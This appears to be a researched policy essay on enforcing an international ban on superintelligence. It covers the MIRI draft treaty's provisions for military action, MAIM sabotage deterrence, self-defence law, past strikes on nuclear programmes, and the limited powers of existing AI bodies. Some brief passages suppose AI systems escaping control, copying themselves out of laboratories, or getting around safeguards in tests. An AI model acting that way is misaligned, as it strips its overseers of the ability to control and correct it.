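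A promise to defend allies wouldn't stop anyone from training a model, since training is not an armed attack, but it could reward countries for joining an AI treaty. Japan and South Korea gave up the option of nuclear weapons partly because the United States promised to defend them, and Scher and colleagues suggest that security benefits could attract countries to an AI treaty in the same way.

Such a treaty could also conflict with alliances. If China destroyed an illegal data centre in Germany, the MIRI draft would oblige the United States not to retaliate, while Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty would oblige it to help Germany. NATO members have promised in Article 8 not to make conflicting agreements, so they would have to settle in advance which obligation would take priority.

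### Protective action in the MIRI draft

In a 2023 article in *Time*, quoted in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that countries joining a moratorium should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Article XII of the MIRI draft turns this idea into treaty language. A party may take protective action, from cyber sabotage and chip seizures to military strikes, if it has "credible evidence" that someone is working towards superintelligence in violation of the draft's limits or is about to start. The target can be a member, a non-member or a private group. The article then sets conditions:

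| Condition | What the draft requires | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Last resort | Sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council come first | Exempts emergencies and urgent cases |
| Proportionality | Only necessary and proportionate action, with little harm to civilians "wherever practical" | The attacker makes the first judgement |
| Limited aims | No annexation, regime change or seizure of resources | Aims can change during a war |
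| Public statement | The attacker explains its purpose, its targets and when it will stop | It can delay the statement for security reasons |
| End | The attack stops once members certify that the activity has ceased, the target verifiably gives up the chips, or the attacker decides the threat is over | Certification may be slow or disputed |
| No reprisals | Parties don't retaliate against an action that meets the conditions | Non-members have promised nothing |
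| Review | The council examines every action afterwards | A council member can veto criticism of itself |

These conditions are stricter than the rules governments have set themselves for past attacks, but the trigger is still very broad. The draft treats any unauthorised training run above its limits as a bid for superintelligence, so a run a third the size of DeepSeek-V3's could in theory justify military action, with only the proportionality rule to prevent it.

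The standard of "credible evidence" is also loose. In August 1998 the United States destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan because it believed, partly from a soil sample, that the factory was involved in making nerve gas. The evidence didn't convince outside experts, and the US government never published proof. Under the MIRI draft, a country could attack on evidence of that quality, and the review would come too late to protect the people inside the targeted site.

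### Sabotage without a treaty

Some strategists expect states to sabotage each other's AI projects whether or not a treaty allows it. In 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang predicted that any superpower would threaten to disable a rival's project to build superintelligence, and that such threats could restrain all sides. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the "mutual assured destruction" of nuclear deterrence.

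Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation, while MAIM relies on the threat to sabotage a project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that MAIM could therefore work even if the victim never learned who was responsible. They would tie the threat mainly to what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research without human help. They expect this to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to intervene. Under their proposal, states would begin with mild measures, escalate only if ignored, and gradually agree on inspections. They regard the sabotage as self-defence because they see a bid for total dominance as the real aggression.

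One objection is that the threat of sabotage may be too weak. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, point out that a state that stops its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. Suppose a project is worth $100 billion and has a one-in-four chance of being sabotaged. Going ahead is worth $75 billion on average, minus the cost of the project, while stopping is worth nothing. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival, because the rival has to spend money on protection and has a reason to choose less alarming methods. That would slow a race, but it wouldn't be enough to enforce a treaty banning superintelligence.

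*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a 2025 paper from MIRI, argues that deterrence by threat of sabotage is stable only if each side can see the other's AI projects and is able to sabotage them. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states may not be able to observe each other's progress reliably enough. A state that can't tell how close its rival is to superintelligence may attack too early or too late.

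Each side would also have to stay vulnerable to attack. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, notes that supporters of MAIM might not want American companies to adopt the strongest cybersecurity, though weak security would also make the models easier to steal. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, instead recommend making the AI industry resilient enough to withstand an attack. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, adds mutual restraint and assurance. Resilience reduces the temptation to strike first, but data centres that could survive an attack would also weaken a treaty's threat of force.

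Delaney estimates how likely such deterrence is to work in a scenario where the United States leads and China is the saboteur. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that China would then delay the American project by at least six months, and a 60% chance that Washington would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that deterrence works. The same figures imply a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down. That is a high risk to accept for a one-in-four chance of success, even though it needn't lead to war. These are one analyst's guesses, though, and racing without deterrence has its own risk of war.

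### Is building superintelligence an armed attack?

The MIRI draft cites Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The middle-power draft goes further and would have its members recognise extremely dangerous AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack.

Existing law gives this claim little support. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice held that supplying weapons to rebels in another country is not an armed attack. Training a model domestically is even further from one. The court also held that international law doesn't limit a state's armaments unless the state has accepted the limit, for example in a treaty.

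Many governments and lawyers accept that a state can strike first if an attack is imminent. The traditional test dates from a dispute over the *Caroline*, a ship that British forces destroyed in American waters in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, wrote that the need for self-defence had to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". In 2004 a panel appointed by the UN secretary-general accepted a right to act against imminent attacks but said states should take more distant threats to the Security Council rather than attack unilaterally.

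Some lawyers define imminence as the last opportunity to prevent an attack, even if the attack is some way off. This definition gives the drafters their best argument. If a superintelligent system could escape control as soon as its developers had trained it, other states would have no later chance to defend themselves. But they would need evidence that a particular training run was likely to produce such a system. A run just above 10^24 FLOP would not meet that standard, though a fully automated research programme that was visibly speeding up might, if other governments could see what was happening inside it.

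Members of a treaty can also consent to force in advance. The African Union's founding treaty, for example, lets the union intervene in a member state to stop genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. Lawyers disagree about whether such consent still counts if the government later objects, and the UN Charter overrides any treaty that conflicts with it. Non-members have given no consent, so the middle-power draft can't turn a superpower's research into an armed attack by defining it as one.

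International law forbids armed reprisals, so a proven treaty breach would not by itself justify an attack. Parties could punish a completed training run with sanctions, but they could lawfully use force only to prevent a danger that still existed.

Governments often ignore these rules, and reactions depend heavily on politics. When Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and claimed self-defence, the Security Council condemned the attack unanimously, with American support. When Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007, most governments said nothing. In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites one day after the IAEA's board had found Iran in breach, and the United States joined the attacks. A breach finding does not authorise the use of force, but it can make an attack easier to defend politically.

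### What attacks on nuclear programmes achieved

Scher and colleagues cite several of these attacks as precedents for protective action. The results are mixed.

| Attack | Immediate effect | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Israel on Iraq, 1981 | Destroyed a reactor before it started | Iraq began a larger secret programme |
| US-led coalition on Iraq, 1991 | Damaged the sites it knew about | Inspectors found and dismantled many more |
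| US and Britain on Iraq, 1998 | Damaged missile factories | No inspections for almost four years |
| Israel on Syria, 2007 | Destroyed an unfinished reactor | Syria neither rebuilt it nor retaliated |
| Cyberattack on Iran, around 2010 | Broke about 1,000 centrifuges | Iran replaced them within months |
| Israel and US on Iran, 2025 | Destroyed or badly damaged the known enrichment plants | Iran shut inspectors out of the bombed sites |
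| Israel and US on Iran, 2026 | Hit nuclear sites again | Inspectors still had no access in November |

Israel's attack on Syria is the clearest success. Syria depended on North Korean help and a single building, so it couldn't easily start again. Israel also kept quiet about the attack for over a decade, which made it easier for Syria not to respond. The MIRI draft would rule out such silence by requiring a public statement. This would make attackers more accountable, but could also make the target's government feel it had to retaliate.

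Iraq reacted differently when it was attacked in 1981. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded that its nuclear effort had been drifting before the attack, which persuaded Saddam Hussein to fund a serious secret weapons programme. By 1991 that programme was much larger than foreign intelligence agencies knew. American planners began the Gulf War with two nuclear sites on their target list, and inspectors later found more than 20. On this evidence the inspectors did more to disarm Iraq than the bombing, though Iraq let them in only because it had lost the war.

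The 2025 attacks on Iran set back its ability to enrich uranium by a few months, according to an early US intelligence assessment, or by up to two years, according to a later Pentagon estimate. The campaign lasted 12 days and killed more than 1,000 people in Iran, by its government's count, and about 30 in Israel. Iran fired missiles at Israeli cities and at an American base in Qatar. A second war began eight months later, on 28 February 2026, and hit nuclear facilities again, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

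Inspectors have meanwhile lost track of Iran's most dangerous material, its highly enriched uranium. The IAEA's estimate that Iran had 440.9 kilograms dates from 13 June 2025, the day the first attacks began. By the agency's usual yardstick, that would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the agency can no longer establish how much uranium there is or where it is. Iran also declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan in 2025 but has never let the agency inspect it (Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026)).

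Each side blames the other for the disruption to inspections. Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" at a board meeting in November 2026, as Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*. Iran's ambassador replied that the attacks had caused the disruption and that holding his country responsible meant blaming the victim (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). Iran has a legal duty to admit inspectors, but its refusal after being bombed was predictable.

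An attack on a data centre would have similar limits. It could destroy chips and interrupt a training run, but the engineers would still know how to train the model, and someone could keep a partly trained copy elsewhere. Replacing 100,000 H100-equivalents would take three to nine months of Huawei's estimated output for 2026. Other states would gain that time only if they also kept up a chip embargo, and they might lose access for their inspectors for much longer. An AI treaty depends on inspectors even more than nuclear controls do, because a new training run could start in any building with enough chips and power.

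### Would an explicit rule make war less likely?

None of the countries in the table above had nuclear weapons when they were attacked, but the two countries most likely to build superintelligence both do. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine either going to war over what looks like harmless research, especially while officials regard superintelligence as science fiction. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might take that risk again if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

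The threat of force can fail in two ways. If China doesn't believe that the United States would bomb a data centre in Sichuan, the threat won't deter it. If the United States does bomb the data centre, the attack may start a nuclear war over a danger that was still uncertain.

Scher and colleagues accept that a treaty could leave the threat of force unstated, as similar agreements often do. They state it because they think a government is less likely to provoke an attack if it knows what would provoke one, and because written conditions make the power to use force harder to abuse. Hendrycks and Khoja see more value in ambiguity. They note that nobody has tested exactly how destructive a cyberattack on American infrastructure would have to be to trigger a nuclear response.

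There is some historical support for making threats explicit. In January 1950 Acheson, by then secretary of state, described an American defence line in Asia that left out South Korea. North Korea invaded five months later, and some historians think the speech encouraged it. But a clear threat can fail. President Obama warned Syria in 2012 that using chemical weapons would cross a red line, and its forces used sarin a year later.

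Illustrative figures show how far an explicit rule would have to deter forbidden projects to reduce the risk of war. Suppose that without the rule there is a 50% chance that one power starts a forbidden project, a 30% chance that the other attacks it, and a 40% chance that the attack leads to a major war. Each forbidden project then carries a 12% risk of war, and the overall risk is 6%. Now suppose the rule raises the chance of an attack to 80%, while its ban on reprisals lowers the chance of escalation to 30%. The risk per project doubles to 24%, so the rule reduces the overall risk only if it cuts the chance of a forbidden project to below 25%.

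| Chance of a forbidden project under the rule | Chance of major war |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4% |
| 25% | 6% |
| 40% | 9.6% |

The rule reduces the risk of war only if it cuts the chance of a forbidden project by more than half. It might if both governments feared superintelligence and trusted the inspectors. If one of them signed reluctantly or thought it could hide a project, the rule could make war more likely. Someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone might accept that higher risk of war because the rule would stop more projects.

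The comparison also depends on what would happen without a treaty. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that both sabotage deterrence and an unrestrained race raise the risk of nuclear escalation, but leaves open which is worse. Rendall and colleagues add that a race would increase the danger of a war over Taiwan. So leaving out a rule about force wouldn't remove the risk of war over AI.

An explicit rule is most convincing against a third country without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed protector. If the United States and China agreed that that country's project was dangerous, they might also persuade the rest of the Security Council to authorise action, as it did over Kuwait. Such agreement between rivals is rare. In 1963 American officials sounded out Moscow about joint action against China's nuclear programme. The Soviets showed no interest, Washington decided against attacking alone,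 and China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

The draft could lower the risk between the two superpowers by requiring the accuser to demand a temporary shutdown of the suspect chips before any attack. A guilty government could then back down without losing the building.

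## Why no international body can enforce limits on AI today

No existing international body could demand that a government shut down suspect chips, or send inspectors to count them. Governments have set up several organisations to study AI, discuss it or write voluntary standards. Only the UN Security Council and the European Union have serious enforcement powers. The Council has never used its powers on AI development, and the EU's apply only to its own market.

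| Body | Members | Binding duty | Inspection | Breach finding | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | 40 experts; all UN members | No | No | No | No |
| Council of Europe convention | States that ratify it | Yes, but general | No | No | No |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Nine countries and the EU | No | Tests, mostly by consent | No | No |
| G7 and OECD processes | Mostly rich democracies | No | No, companies report on themselves | No | No |
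| China's world AI organisation | 29 founders | No limits announced | No | No | No |
| UN Security Council | 15 states, five with vetoes | Could impose one | Could order it | Yes | Yes |
| European Union | 27 states | Yes, for models on its market | Can evaluate models | Yes | Yes |

### Bodies that study and advise

The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. It appointed the panel's 40 experts in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The experts serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence on AI once a year, in reports that must be "non-prescriptive" and leave out military uses. The Global Dialogue is a meeting of governments and other interested groups, scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. It ends with a non-binding summary by its chairs.

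The panel could still make a treaty more likely. Governments set up a similar panel on climate change in 1988, four years before they signed the first climate treaty, and its reports gave negotiators a common account of the problem. The AI panel has less access to evidence than climate scientists do, because a few companies hold much of it and the panel has no right to see their unreleased models.

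The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, wrote the first binding international treaty on AI. The treaty opened for signature in September 2024. Its signatories include the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and the EU, but not China. It takes effect after five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council of Europe members, and fewer than five had done so by the start of 2026.

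Even in force, the convention would do little about frontier AI. Its parties must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. But it leaves out national defence, lets governments exempt national security work, and mostly excludes research on systems not yet in use. A government that secretly trained a model with 10^27 FLOP in a military laboratory would probably still comply. Each government can also choose how to deal with private companies. The parties report on their own compliance to a conference that has no inspectors and can't impose penalties.

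National AI safety institutes are the closest thing to inspectors. They test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the EU launched a network of them in November 2024. China is not a member. The network, which dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, runs joint tests and compares methods.

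The American and British institutes see unreleased models because companies agree to show them. A company that refused would break no international rule. Scholefield and colleagues propose letting the network order a pause, but each member country would first have to pass a law giving its institute that power.

The G7 countries agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023. It asks companies to look for risks, report incidents and protect their models from theft. Since 2025 the OECD, a group of 38 mostly rich countries, has collected companies' own reports on how they follow the code. About 20 organisations took part in the first round, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Nobody checks the reports, and any company can stop submitting them. The OECD's principles on AI, endorsed by nearly 50 governments, are also only a recommendation.

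China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, in July 2025. Beijing said its purpose was to share technology, help developing countries and bring national rules and standards closer together. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly from the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Those nations and China add up to 29, the same as the organisation's number of founding members. The organisation may influence which standards poorer countries adopt. But the United States is not a member, and it is very unlikely to admit inspectors from an organisation led by its main rival.

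### What the Security Council could do

If the Security Council decided that building superintelligence threatened the peace, it could order every UN member to pass laws against it. The order would legally bind even countries that had never signed an AI treaty, though they might not comply.

The UN Security Council has imposed rules on every state before. In early 2004, investigators exposed a network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan that had sold nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. That April, the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to guard materials for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, control their export, and outlaw attempts by "non-State actors" to make or acquire such weapons. Some governments objected that the Council's 15 members were writing laws for the whole world, which normally requires a treaty.

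A version for AI could require states to license large training runs, protect the finished models from theft and track exports of advanced chips. It would matter more than the original in one respect, because private companies build nearly all frontier AI, while a rule about private groups doesn't limit the main nuclear arsenals, which governments build.

UN Security Council Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as someone "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". An AI resolution with the same wording might not cover a company licensed by its own government. The US could license OpenAI, China could license Alibaba, and both companies could continue development. The resolution would restrain only terrorists, criminals and developers whose own governments wanted to stop them.

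Enforcement of Resolution 1540 is also weak. A committee reads the reports that states send and offers help to those that fall behind, but it has no inspectors and can't punish anyone. The Council would need a new decision to penalise a state for ignoring the resolution, and any permanent member could veto it.

The permanent members accepted Resolution 1540 because it required almost no change to their own weapons programmes. An AI resolution that did not restrict American and Chinese laboratories might pass for the same reason. Resolution 1540 already covers a private group that uses AI to make a biological weapon, since it bans the weapon however the group designs it. A new resolution could add duties for developers whose models might help such a group. This is probably the most that the United States and China would allow, but it would not limit superintelligence.

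Agreement in the Council on international limits looks distant. On 23 September 2026 it heard from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who asked for international safeguards. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios replied that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with a new "global governance structure", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said every country should be free to choose its AI technology and accused unnamed powers of seeking "digital hegemony". The French foreign minister, whose government had called the meeting, compared AI to the atom in the 1940s and said the world must regulate AI.

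### What the European Union can do

The EU has all four elements that an enforceable treaty would need. Its AI Act requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A model is presumed to fall under these rules if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, if necessary with access to the source code. If it finds a breach, it can restrict the model's sale in the EU or order the company to withdraw it. It can also fine the company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company can't veto these decisions but can appeal to the EU's courts.

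These powers apply to American and Chinese companies that offer their models in Europe, but not to companies that stay out of the European market or to AI that a government uses only for defence or national security.

The Act's reach into a company's internal work is less clear. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, though not tests in real-world conditions. But once a developer markets a model in the EU, the Commission interprets the developer's duties in its guidelines as covering the model's whole life, starting with the main training run. A developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP, which may be before training ends.

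It is unclear whether the Act covers a model that never goes on sale. The Act's preamble suggests that its rules don't cover a model used only for internal processes, unless those processes are essential to a product for others or affect people's rights. A company that kept its best model to speed up its own AI research, the use that most worries supporters of a treaty, could argue that it was exempt. The Commission could reply that the model was helping to build products for European customers, and the courts would have to decide.

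The penalties would also be too small to stop a company that expected to win the race. Suppose a developer has a turnover of $50 billion a year, a fifth of it from Europe. The largest fine would be $1.5 billion, and exclusion from the EU would cost up to $10 billion a year in sales. If a forbidden project were worth $100 billion to the company, as in the earlier example, even a fine it was certain to receive would cancel only 1.5% of the gain. Exclusion would have to last ten years to cancel all of it.

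The Act also sets no limit on the size of a training run. A company could train a model with a thousand times the compute that the MIRI draft allows and break no European rule, provided it handled the risks as the Act requires. The EU has shown that a regulator can hold enforcement powers over frontier developers in other countries, but those powers depend on developers wanting access to its market, so the same method wouldn't work on a foreign government's secret project.

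### Trump and Xi in 2026

The United States and China, the two governments that could change this, met three times in 2026. President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, the first visit by a US president in nine years according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). He and President Xi agreed to start government talks on AI. In July, Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned talks as the first US-China dialogue on AI under the Trump administration. Specialists writing in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how much the new channels would achieve.

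The September summit in Washington produced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue, due to meet by November. The US and China also agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. AI researchers use the word differently, so an official "Super Intelligence Dialogue" need not discuss what they mean by superintelligence. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications, and that the summit brought no major breakthroughs.

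Some people compared the new channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The United States and the Soviet Union filled a similar gap in 1971 by agreeing to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon. An AI equivalent could list the events that must be reported, such as a model copying itself out of a laboratory or agents attacking another country's computers. Without a list, a government that doesn't report an accident hasn't violated any commitment.

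Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced an understanding on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing it both as an understanding that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and as one that they should be involved before the launch of any "major military operation".

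Under the second version, a general could approve an offensive and leave AI to choose every target. "Involved" is just as vague, since an officer who approves a hundred targets in a minute would count as involved. And no outsider could tell from the wreckage whether a human had approved a strike. The understanding resembles one that President Biden reached with President Xi in November 2024, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both are useful statements of intent, but neither set up a way to check compliance.

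At the same summit, Trump ruled out anything stronger. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) reports that he told the other leaders the United States opposes "any form of robust regulation" and "won't allow that to happen". Anadolu Ajansı's Turkish report, *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), instead has him opposing "globalist" regulation, which would be a narrower objection. Either objection rules out a treaty body. He had already told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI.

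Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that Xi called for cooperation on safety and for AI to stay under human control. He also urged the region to adopt AI more widely, calling it one of the "engines of innovation-driven growth". Xi has not publicly offered to cap Chinese companies' training runs or to let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres, so his remarks do not show that Beijing is ready for binding limits or that Washington is the only obstacle. As long as Trump refuses to negotiate, Xi can call for cooperation without having to say what limits he would accept.

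The two leaders expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They appear to have left tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce for that meeting, according to AsiaOne.

### Governments that want more

Other governments have asked for stronger oversight. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) cites recent cases in which AI systems got around the safeguards in their tests. British Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband told the Security Council that Britain would seek a single set of global standards when it leads the G20 in 2027.

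In November the French presidency published a further appeal, the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). It affirms a "common responsibility" to build advanced AI that is safe, secure and widely available. Few governments would dispute that goal, but it is not a duty that a state could be caught breaking.

These governments could create a testing body without the superpowers and require its approval for any AI sold in their countries, much as the EU does now. But most frontier training takes place in the United States and China, so the body would test a model only if its developer wanted to sell in those governments' markets. To go further, the governments would have to use their leverage over the chip supply chain, and those that depend on American protection have so far been unwilling to do that.

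### Why states have granted no more

The most obvious reason is rivalry between the United States and China. Trump told the UN that the United States was leading China "by a lot" and would stay ahead, and a government that believes it is ahead sees a limit as giving up its lead. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University argues in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that strong joint action is very difficult because they value AI so much in global competition. Suspicion adds to the problem. Asia Times reports that before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators claimed Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the race. If each side treats the other's interest in safety as a sign of weakness, neither will want to raise the subject first.

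Governments also want to keep AI available to their armed forces. The UN panel, the Council of Europe convention and the EU's AI Act all leave out military AI. European governments insisted on this exemption when they wrote the AI Act, even though it is the world's strictest AI law. A state could therefore put a dangerous project outside the scope of all three by moving it to the defence ministry.

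Secrecy makes AI inspections harder for governments to accept than nuclear inspections were. An inspector counting uranium cylinders can't take the uranium, but one inspecting an AI system could copy the model's weights and training code. A government has to trust that foreign inspectors won't pass these to its rivals. Better technical methods might reduce this risk by checking how operators use chips without revealing the code. Until those methods work, the governments with the most advanced models have the most to lose from inspections.

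OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked the Security Council for more international oversight than the White House will accept. But they asked for common standards, tests and incident reports, not for a body that could stop them from training a model. Both companies released new models in the week after they called for a slower pace, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). The White House seems to care more about the economy than about the companies' requests. Trump said that he would not "stifle growth" of something bigger than the Industrial Revolution.

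Many officials also doubt that the danger is real. Trump has called fears about AI a "hoax", and in Shenzhen he described the technology as "almost completely good", though with some bad elements that need careful management. Someone who holds that view has no reason to give a foreign organisation power over American companies, even if its voting rules are well designed.

Even governments that take the danger seriously may fear a body strong enough to enforce limits. An organisation able to enter any large data centre and shut it down would have great power over the world economy, and whoever controlled it could use that power to hold others back. Fu Cong's warning about hegemony and American complaints about "globalist" rules express different versions of this fear. The MIRI draft would do little to ease either, because it gives control to two countries and the rest would have to trust them.

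Some of these reasons could fade faster than others. A serious accident might change officials' minds about the risk within weeks, but it wouldn't end the rivalry between the United States and China. The history of nuclear inspections suggests that inspectors tend to gain new powers slowly, after failures. They discovered the extent of Iraq's secret nuclear programme in 1991, but the IAEA's board didn't approve a stronger inspection agreement until 1997, and it applied only to countries that chose to accept it.

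### Informal coordination instead of a treaty

If no treaty body is possible soon, the United States and China could coordinate without one. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, recommends that the two governments find a way to define urgent safety concerns and share AI research. This might give them a chance to keep AI under human control despite their competition.

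The best argument for informal agreements is that they can be reached faster. The IAEA began work in July 1957, more than three and a half years after President Eisenhower proposed it. If AI talks took as long, and training methods improved at the rate Scher and colleagues assume, a cap of 10^24 FLOP proposed at the start would, by the end, allow developers to train a model that would have needed 5 × 10^25 FLOP when talks began.

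An informal understanding also avoids the US Senate, where a treaty needs a two-thirds majority. President Clinton signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests in 1996, but the Senate rejected it three years later, and it has never taken effect. Governments may also reveal more to each other in private than they would accept a legal duty to reveal.

Informal restraint has sometimes gone further than treaties. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw thousands of short-range nuclear weapons from its forces abroad and its ships. Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev replied with similar cuts within about a week. They signed no treaty and sent no inspectors. But the Soviet Union was breaking up, and both leaders wanted those weapons back under central control. Neither had much to gain by cheating, whereas both sides in a race to superintelligence would.

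The pause in nuclear testing from 1958 to 1961 is a closer parallel. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing while they negotiated a ban, without any agreed inspections. At the end of August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume, and it began the next day. It carried out dozens of tests that autumn, including the largest explosion ever made, and had clearly been preparing during the pause. The United States carried out a small underground test within two weeks, but did not resume testing in the atmosphere until the following April. If a country broke an AI pause in the same way, a delay of that length in its rivals' response could decide the race.

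Governments would be as tempted to cheat on an informal limit on training as on a formal one. An informal limit would need the same inspectors, and they would have less legal protection if the host country asked them to leave. It also would not by itself bind companies, so each government would still need a law or an order requiring its own laboratories to stop.

Personal understandings between leaders are also fragile. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Trump told Xi they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Trump's term ends in January 2029. A successor can abandon either a personal understanding or a treaty, but leaving a treaty usually requires notice, which warns other governments.

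Informal coordination is therefore better suited to commitments that neither side gains much by breaking. Each government wants to hear quickly if the other's AI escapes control, and each benefits if the other learns how to prevent it. The incident channel is a sensible place to start, and the two governments could agree on what to report through it without a treaty. Informal coordination is less suited to an agreement to stop training, because a state that secretly continued might gain more than it could by breaking any ordinary promise.
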